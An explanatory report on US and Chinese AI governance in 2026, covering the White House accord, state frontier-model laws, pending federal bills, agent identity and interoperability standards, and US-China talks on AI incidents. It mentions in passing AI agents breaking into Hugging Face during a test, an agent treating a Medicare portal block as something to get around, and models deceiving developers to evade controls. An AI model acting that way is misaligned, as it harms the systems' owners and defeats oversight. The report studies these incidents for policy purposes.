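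The accord has four layers. Each company runs controls that monitor its models and keep them from unintentionally accessing other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, as does an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The government does not appoint the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method. Two auditors could therefore pass two companies on very different grounds.

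The first deadlines came out of a meeting between officials and the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. It is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls against models entering systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards must be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review their compliance, which is a weaker promise.

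If a signatory's agent harms someone, the accord commits the company to finding and fixing the fault. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints the text, which says issues should be "promptly identified and resolved". The accord doesn't require the company to tell the government, the public or the victim, or to pay anyone, and there is no penalty for breaking it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

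The promises may still have some legal weight. American consumer law bars companies from deceiving the public, so a state attorney general could pursue a signatory that announced an audit and never carried it out. The accord also leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later. A group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities about 120 days after Trump announced it on 4 October, or around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

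### What California and New York require

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, compares them. The laws cover agents only indirectly, because they apply to the underlying model and its developer.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

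New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois adds yearly independent audits.

The short deadlines apply to very few incidents. In California a critical safety incident means one of these:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
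- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Only the last item could have required OpenAI to report it, and lawyers could dispute whether the intrusion qualified.

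### Washington's attempts to override the states

Republicans in Washington have tried to override, or preempt, these laws since 2025. Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the House's ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed.

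Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* (Farmer 2026) explains that states can keep enforcing each law until a court blocks it.

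States have sometimes dropped or weakened AI legislation under pressure, without a court ruling. In February the White House wrote to a Utah legislative leader that a Republican's bill on frontier models was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one before a judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Neither case proves that the pressure decided the outcome, since state legislators also hear from many local companies.

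In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on how companies build models for three years. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower but would still have barred states from adding requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes Trahan's revision of 19 November, which would set a federal minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place.

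### Three bills in Congress

The debate now centers on three frontier AI bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. The table draws mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Two House Democrats and one Republican |
| Status on 5 December | Original in committee since July; revision lacks a Republican sponsor | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft of 2 December |
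| Approval before release | Not required, but the government could block dangerous models | Required for advanced models | Models must meet federal standards; the commerce secretary could block release |
| Who tests | Independent private verifiers | Independent private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | None noted by Hashim and colleagues | None noted by Hashim and colleagues | Developer liable for harm to third parties |

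Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also test models before companies use them internally, which better fits the known accidents. However, the intrusion happened during a test, so the evaluators would need more secure sandboxes than OpenAI had.

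The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and require people to stay in charge of AI research. Its weakness is that most of its provisions would start 18 months after it became law, though the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those provisions would take effect in December 2028, about a year after China's mandatory standard for agents is due.

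Its chances depend on the next Congress, since bills that haven't passed lapse when the current one ends in early January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, including up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A bill is therefore much more likely to become law if Trump will sign it, and he has dismissed warnings that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax".

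### An accidental break-in

In a hypothetical case, a developer in San Francisco sends an agent to collect freight prices. The agent gets past a login page at a shipping company in Ningbo, copies customer records and crashes the booking system for a day. Nobody is hurt, but the shipping company loses $3 million. The developer's staff find out on 11 January 2027.

| Rule | Must the developer report? | To whom | By when |
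|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the agent deceived the developer in the way described above | Office of Emergency Services | 26 January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same test | State regulators | 14 January |
| White House Accord | Only inside the company | Internal team and board committee | No deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act, if it were law | Possibly, but not if it happened in a structured test | Department of Homeland Security | 26 January |

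The last row is a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face intrusion. It would let the government order a shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for refusing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Because of these exclusions, the bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted it.

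The developer may well not have to report to anyone. If it does, the report goes to state officials in California and New York. None of these rules requires it to tell the shipping company or the Chinese government. OpenAI voluntarily told Hugging Face and Australia about its agents.

The answer changes if a customer was running the agent, because the state laws put the duty to report on whoever trained the model. An import business in Ohio that sent the agent to Ningbo would have no such duty, and the developer would have one only if it found out what the agent did. If the business had built its agent on a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, the developer would be Moonshot in Beijing, which would have no record of what the copy did.

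The shipping company pays for the damage unless it can make someone else pay. A criminal case would be difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) observes that the Hugging Face intrusion would amount to several felonies if a human had done it. But the main federal hacking law punishes people who get into computers intentionally, and here no person meant to.

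The company's remaining option is to sue for negligence. It would have to show that the developer took too little care, and the developer holds the logs that the company would need as evidence. American courts also often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. The company could sue in China instead, but it would need an American court to enforce the judgment, because the leading American developers have few assets in China to seize.

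The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could substantially change the developer's incentives. Suppose a stronger sandbox costs $1 million and would have prevented the accident. If the shipping company has a one-in-five chance of recovering its $3 million, the developer expects to pay $600,000 and saves money by not buying the sandbox. If the developer were certain to pay the full $3 million, it would buy the sandbox. The rule's effect would depend largely on the final text, including whether victims would still have to prove carelessness and whether foreign companies could claim compensation.

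### Light rules or binding ones?

The best argument for light rules is that they can take effect quickly. The accord's first deadline falls three months after the signing, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it. Agents change so fast that a detailed statute might regulate products nobody uses any more. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework opposed creating a new federal AI regulator and favored existing agencies and industry-led standards.

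The other main argument is about China. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against regulating America "into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", in a statement printed in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. This is an argument for one national rule, which could still be strict. Houchin was co-sponsoring a draft that would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits every six months.

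How much an American rule helps China depends on the type of rule. If every American release had to wait 30 days for approval, models would arrive at the same pace but a month late, so the 93-day lead that Raschka measured in December would fall to about 63 days and stay there. A limit on how fast capabilities may improve would keep shrinking the lead every year, while a reporting duty would have almost no effect on it. People who cite the race with China as a reason to oppose all regulation are treating these rules as if they had the same effect.

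Supporters of binding rules say voluntary ones fail when they are most needed. Schiff blames the profit motive and "a collective action problem", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that spends an extra month on safety loses customers to one that doesn't. A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies and cover companies that stayed out of the accord. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, though China's own mandatory standard will.

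Some developers have asked for rules. Anthropic's chief executive called in September for slower development of AI's abilities, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. The laws they would accept may be much milder. Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. It would require tests, safety plans and incident reports to the Commerce Department. But the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The damage from the break-in at Ningbo was 0.3% of that sum. The bill would also override some state laws, including those on incident reporting.

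Agreement looks most likely on reporting. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, says that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The open question is which incidents developers would have to report. A duty modelled on California's would miss most of what agents have done so far. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a broader duty. Developers would have to report any loss of control over autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This would cover the Ningbo case, even though nobody was hurt.

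## Can agents and rules from the two countries work together?

The freight agent in the Ningbo example would not have had to break in if the shipping company could have checked who sent it and what it was allowed to see. Engineers in both countries are building such checks. American and Chinese agents can already exchange messages because anyone can use the main message formats. Establishing trust is harder, since China is creating its own system for identifying agents while the Americans are extending the ones that people and websites already use.

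### How agents connect

An interoperability protocol is a shared technical language that lets agents, tools and services from different makers work together. Suppose 100 companies make agents and 1,000 merchants want to sell to those agents. Without a shared protocol, every pair needs its own connection, or 100,000 in all. With one protocol, each participant writes one connection, for a total of 1,100. If everyone supports two rival protocols, the total is 2,200, which is wasteful but manageable.

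The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created in 2024, connects agents to tools. The tool's owner runs a program that gives the agent a list of the tool's functions and the information each one needs. The agent's scaffolding then sends requests in the same format whether the tool is a calendar or a warehouse database. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer software, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download such software repeatedly, so the number of users is much smaller.

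Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created, lets one agent give a task to another and receive the result. In June 2025, Google handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to MCPowered, a website about MCP, most agent platforms in commercial use support both A2A and MCP.

China's Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) covers both jobs. It is the basis of the country's first national standard for connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, which the authorities released in seven parts on 26 June. In the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), officials acknowledge MCP and A2A but say that neither has produced a consensus or fully meets the industry's needs, which they don't specify.

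### Digital IDs for agents

*AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes how the Chinese standard identifies agents. A company registers its agent with an identity provider, which verifies it, opens an account and issues a unique code and credentials. The provider can later suspend or revoke them. Two agents must check each other's identity before they interact.

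Providers issued more than 2,000 identity codes for AI agents at a conference in Beijing in July, according to Lin and Zhang's *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026). That is a small start, given that platforms in Shanghai alone had removed 14,000 non-compliant agents the month before. China's national standard for connecting agents is only guidance, which leaves room for several technical approaches, as Ma notes in *The Agent's Architecture* (2026). But SAC, the standards agency, plans to make the identity code mandatory after trials. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, warns in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) that every agent operating in China, including foreign ones, may then need a code.

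NIST wants to adapt existing standards to AI agents rather than introduce a new identity card. One such standard is OAuth, which lets a person give one service limited access to another without sharing a password. In an August post described in @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned against letting agents use their owners' passwords, because nobody can then tell whether the person or the agent acted.

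In October, NIST followed up with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST admits today's technology doesn't fully meet all ten. A practical guide is to follow.

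American companies are also building a directory, the Agent Name Service (ANS), which moved to the Linux Foundation in November. It ties each agent to an internet domain that its operator controls and records every registration in a public log, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. Controlling a domain is weak evidence about a company, since a scammer can buy one for a few dollars. A Chinese code could carry more information because a provider verifies the agent first, but a foreign merchant would have to trust the provider. The code would also give the Chinese authorities an easy way to block an agent.

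### One order from Portland to Shenzhen

Suppose Maya, who owns a café in Portland, Oregon, tells her agent to buy a coffee machine pump from a parts dealer in Shenzhen. She sets a $90 limit and has the permission expire that evening. Her agent has an ANS name, and the dealer's agent has a Chinese identity code.

The dealer's system looks up the name, confirms that the registration exists and that nobody has revoked it, and sends Maya's agent a random number. The agent signs the number with a secret key, and the dealer's system checks the signature against the public key in the directory. An impostor could copy the name but would not have the secret key.

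Maya's agent should check the dealer too, which is harder. It needs access to the Chinese provider that issued the code and a reason to believe the provider's answer. If it has neither, it could rely on the dealer's web address or on a marketplace that vouches for the dealer.

The order needs two permissions. Maya's lets the agent spend up to $90. The dealer's lets a visiting agent see prices and place orders but not read other customers' records. ANS doesn't help here because it covers only an agent's identity. MCP does handle permission, and its July version requires agents to check which login service issued an authorisation. The Agentic AI Foundation, which runs the protocol, explains that agents deal with many services at once, and without this check a dishonest service could trick an agent into handing over an authorisation meant for another.

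The pump costs $84. MCP and A2A carry the messages, but a bank or card company moves the money. The bank or card company should check that the amount is within Maya's limit, that her permission hasn't expired and that the payee is the dealer her agent identified. If shipping raises the price to $97, the payment fails and Maya has to decide whether to pay the higher price. Payment by agents is also unsettled in China, where the Implementation Opinions list it as a subject for research. Daily News' *China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability*, an unsigned digest, says the latest version of AIP handles settlement.

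Maya approved a set of limits rather than each step. NIST favours this approach because people who are constantly asked for approval start clicking yes without reading. The Chinese Opinions include a category of decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, which would fit the same arrangement.

### Who writes the standards

The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after MCP and related projects. All eight of its top-tier members are American: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Top-tier members pay $350,000 each and second-tier members pay $200,000, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*.

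Chinese companies have joined the Agentic AI Foundation's second membership tier. The foundation announced Huawei and Lenovo as members in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Alibaba and Visa followed in August, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). By October, when Ant Group joined, the foundation had 305 members, including NIST. Paying for membership doesn't give a company control of the technology, since the engineers who maintain each protocol still make most of the technical decisions.

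Huawei helped to write China's national standard and was among the first organisations to try out AIP, according to Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. It also worked with Tencent, ZTE and others on a separate Chinese protocol for agents to establish trust, which GMT8 Press says they published on the American site GitHub as well as a Chinese one. Lenovo is one of 18 organisations backing the national standard's pilot, according to Daily News. China therefore has competing protocols of its own, and its largest companies have not committed to a single one.

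Chinese engineers are also active in the older internet standards bodies. Chang Gaowei, who started the open-source Agent Network Protocol, co-chairs a group on agent protocols at the World Wide Web Consortium, according to the slides in *AWiki* (Chang, 2026). At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic technical standards, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei submitted a draft, *Intent-based Agent Interconnection Protocol at Agent Gateway* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A team from Tsinghua University and a Beijing laboratory presented another, *AI Agent Discovery and Invocation Protocol* (Chao, Cui and Du, 2026). Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing until the IETF adopts it. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, has its own series of agent standards, listed in *AI Agents*.

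### How the two regulatory systems compare

A shared protocol doesn't settle which country's law applies to an agent. The two systems differ most in what triggers a legal duty.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| When a duty begins | Mainly when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China | In some states, when a company develops a very powerful model |
| Who may inspect a model | Regulators, including its training data and algorithms | Testers and auditors whom the company admits; Illinois requires yearly audits |
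| What companies must report | Filings and safety assessments before launch; network security incidents | A narrow class of serious incidents, to state officials |
| What is voluntary | The Implementation Opinions, Framework 3.0, the agent connection standard and the industry pledge | NIST's standards, federal testing before release and the White House Accord |

Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that China's rules on generative AI also cover training data and how workers label it, but these duties fall on the company providing the service. A model that a laboratory uses only internally could therefore escape them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. California's law can apply to a model before its release.

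Chinese regulators have a clearer right to look inside a model than American federal officials do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving an independent evaluator a permanent place in a laboratory during training, but neither country does this.

The two countries also classify accidents differently, so their governments could count the same accidents and get different totals. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, which include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They define a control incident as one in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that breach their operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent's action counts as instructed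 even if the agent is obeying an order that an attacker hid in an email. China's Framework 3.0, by contrast, lists goals planted by attackers among the risks specific to agents.

### One company in both markets

Suppose a hotel group offers a booking agent to guests in Chicago and Chengdu. In China the agent has to go through the filings and assessments for public AI services, and it may soon need an identity code. It would probably use a Chinese model there, because the leading American developers don't offer theirs in mainland China. In Chicago the group has to follow consumer and privacy law, but not the state laws on powerful models, which apply to the models' developers.

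The hotel could use the same booking software and perhaps the same protocol in both cities. It would have to test the agent twice, because two models can respond differently to the same request, and keep two sets of records. Chinese law requires a security assessment, a standard contract or a certification for many transfers of personal data abroad, so head office might not be able to read the Chengdu logs on the day something goes wrong.

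The gap is wider when a delivery company in Ohio downloads Kimi K3 and builds an agent on it. The Chinese duties probably don't apply, because the company serves nobody in China. Zhao also says that merely publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service to the public. The American state laws place their duties on Moonshot, the model's developer, so only ordinary law clearly covers the Ohio company.

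If an Ohio company ran an agent on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, it could register the agent under its own domain, and a merchant checking the registration wouldn't learn that the model was Chinese. That is sensible for most purposes, since the company controls the agent. But if researchers found a dangerous flaw in Kimi K3, nobody could use the directory of registered agents to warn everyone running agents on it. Adding the model's name and version to each registration would help, although dishonest operators could enter false information.

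### Will agent networks split in two?

Geopolitechs warns that if American and Chinese agent systems are completely incompatible, AI could fragment as the internet has. China's plans lend this some support. Chinese officials are dissatisfied with the American protocols, and a mandatory code would let the government decide which agents may operate in the country. China also plans to publish English, Russian and Arabic versions of the standard and to cooperate with Southeast Asian countries. SESEC thinks China will probably develop its protocols at home and then propose them to international bodies, which could spread a rival system as easily as produce a common one.

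The shared protocols and memberships suggest instead that agents from the two countries could work together, but the memberships are weak evidence. Huawei can easily afford $200,000 to monitor its competitors. Stronger evidence is that companies such as Alibaba want foreign customers and that supporting a second message format takes little work. A merchant in Shenzhen who sells to both Maya and Mrs Luo has good reason to support both formats.

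The two countries are more likely to end up with separate identity systems for agents than separate message formats, because governments can require their own identity codes and refuse to recognise anyone else's. This would probably produce two networks joined by gateways, services that check an agent's identity on one side and vouch for it on the other. Trade could continue through them, much as it does through banks with accounts in both countries. But the gateways would be attractive targets for spies, and either government could close them in a dispute.

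### Which rules have to match?

Geopolitechs suggests that the two countries need at least a basic consensus on safety protocols, records, permissions and risk controls. For an order like Maya's, that consensus could be modest. Each side needs a way to find out who is responsible for an agent and how to reach them. The identity systems can differ, as passports do, if each side can read and check the other's.

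When one country cancels an agent's credential, the credential has to stop working quickly in the other. An agent with a stolen credential, acting every twelve seconds like the average agent in the Hugging Face intrusion, could take 7,200 actions if the other country learned of the cancellation a day later. If credentials expired after ten minutes, it could take only 50 actions. Short-lived credentials would therefore protect both countries even if their governments weren't communicating.

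Records in both countries need to include the same basic information, such as the time, the agent's identity, the action and the permission it relied on. Investigators abroad also need a lawful way to see them. Developers in both countries would have to train and restrict their agents to stop when a system refuses them. The agent in the Medicare portal treated a block as something to get around, and no identity system would have prevented that.

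Most other rules can differ. Maya's order will still go through if China reviews what chatbots write and requires filings before launch while the United States does neither. Even the rules on when a person must approve a purchase can differ, as long as agents can communicate them and follow the stricter one. If Chinese dealers had to get a person's confirmation for orders above 500 yuan, roughly $70, Maya's agent would have to ask her about the $84 pump, even though she had allowed it to spend up to $90.

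## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

Engineers and companies could settle most of what an order like Maya's needs, but promises about weapons, spying and accidents have to come from governments. Washington and Beijing have written down very few. They made their one firm written commitment in 2024, agreeing to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. In September 2026 they announced in writing that they would hold talks on AI and set up an incident channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. A broader promise about AI and military decisions came out of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November, but the details come from one American official's television interview.

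### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

The two governments rarely sign a joint text after a summit. Each usually publishes its own readout, a short summary of the meeting, so the best evidence of an agreement is a point that appears in both readouts.

When President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, both governments said they would begin talks on AI. Officials held one round of talks, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

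Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The Chinese readout made the same point. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with this result. The promise was fairly easy to make, since neither government had proposed handing the decision to a machine. It includes no way to check compliance, and it doesn't mention software that warns a president of an attack or suggests a response. According to the newsletter, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed controls and bring in other nuclear powers.

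Biden left office two months after Lima, and the two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks for the rest of 2025.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Afterwards China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, but doesn't mention AI. The American account of the AI talks came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements.

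The Chinese government had issued a written announcement of a dialogue, while the American side had offered only Bessent's description. He said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese announcement gave no subject for the dialogue. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider scope, calling for a "race to the top" on safety.

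Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, by mid-July at the latest, but they started in late September. By then China had launched its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries and no major Western democracies. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI on the summit agenda because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after these new partnerships. Bessent had been promoting the talks since May, two months before the organization's launch, so that can't be the whole explanation.

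### The September talks and the Washington summit

On Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents. The proposal covers incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Leaving out chips made agreement easier but set aside one of Xi's main requests. China's safety framework had listed foreign export controls as an AI risk only a week earlier.

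By 26 September, both governments had announced a deal in nearly identical terms. According to the American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would meet again "by November 2026", and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same three points, using "artificial intelligence" instead of "super intelligence". These three procedural commitments are the firmest the two governments have made about AI since 2024. Neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

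The two sides differ most clearly on terminology. The White House said they had agreed to use "super intelligence", and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Chinese officials have kept their own term.

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue for their two countries, held a session during the trade talks of 20 to 23 September, though some reports described the November meeting as the first. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* cites a Chinese commerce ministry statement that places the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. This helps because Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But both are economic officials, whereas diplomats and national security staff led the Geneva talks.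 A quarrel over tariffs could also now interrupt the talks on AI.

The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They announced this separately from the AI channel. A call about a drone that had strayed towards a destroyer might belong on either channel or both.

### From terrorists to accidents

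In May, Bessent said he wanted to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. By September, his main proposal was a warning system for incidents. Neither government has explained the change, but the summer's events were probably a major reason. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaving models four days before Bessent made his proposal. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, Beijing could mistake it for an attack by the United States.

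Warnings are also easier to agree on because a call about an accident doesn't require either country to give up a product. Keeping models away from criminals would mean restricting which weights companies can publish, and China's strongest models are open-weight. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted by aisafetychina, warned in May against using AI security as a reason to treat open-source models and cloud services as security threats.

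The idea of a channel had support in China before Bessent proposed it. In the days before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. Xiao suggested joint exercises and channels for communicating about incidents, among other remedies. Sun's list of subjects for cooperation included loss of control over agents. Neither Xiao nor Sun was speaking for the government.

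On 28 September, a reporter suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that the new arrangement seemed closer to Washington's narrow focus on safety and warnings than to the broad multilateral approach China had long favoured, with ethical guidelines and human control of AI. ET Net (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service, reports that the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated China's support for the UN and said Beijing was also willing to use the bilateral dialogue. Guo did not dispute the comparison. Beijing seems to have accepted a narrower agreement than it wanted without giving up on a broader one.

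The older aim also remains. In September, Bessent said future talks could cover protocols for responding to critical threats. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, these included autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. This is the clearest official mention of agents in connection with the talks. The September announcements don't use the word "agent", though an agent breaking into a foreign network would be an obvious example of an incident.

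In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The agenda had grown from terrorists to accidents and then to testing within six months, before the incident channel was working.

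### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to VOA, the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks.

Beijing's account differs from that of Bessent, who described an agreement between the two presidents limited to military matters. Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should cooperate to head off AI's security risks and keep the technology "under human control". Xi's proposal covers all AI, including civilian AI, and Xinhua did not report in that sentence that Trump accepted it.

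Both accounts could be true, since Xi could have made the general appeal and also agreed to the military point. But in a dispute, an American official could cite only a colleague's interview, and a Chinese official could reply that Xi had called for human control in general and accepted no rule about weapons. The 2024 nuclear statement is much harder to dispute because both governments published it and it concerns one specific decision.

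Bessent also described the agreement in three ways that would allow different things. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

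| What the software does | A human in "any" decision | No autonomy in "major" actions | No "major" operation launched without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders tank parts without asking anyone | Not allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shoots down a missile aimed at a ship | Not allowed, unless switching the system on counts as involvement | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Picks every target in an offensive that a general has ordered | Depends on whether the general's order is enough | Probably not allowed | Allowed |
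| Starts an offensive by itself | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

All three versions rule out a machine starting a war by itself. They differ on lesser decisions, which cover most of what the two militaries are building. The first version is so strict that a navy following it literally might have to switch off automatic missile defences. It would also make the second version redundant, because a rule that covers every decision already covers the major ones. The presidents therefore more likely meant the narrower reading, especially as Bessent used the word "major" twice and American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

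"Major" needs a definition too. A country that sank a coastguard boat could consider the act minor even if the country that lost the boat considered it major. Bessent also spoke of decisions "that SI makes", which implies that the software decides and a person is somehow involved. An officer who approves a recommendation in two seconds is involved in that sense. Such involvement would probably do little to prevent escalation, for the reasons that the invented Taiwan crisis illustrated.

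The statement still has some value. An American treasury secretary has publicly said that China's leader agreed to a limit on military AI, and Xinhua's account contains nothing that would make it awkward for Beijing to confirm the agreement later. If the two governments want a written text, they could start with the narrowest of the three versions.

### How Trump's opposition to regulation fits in

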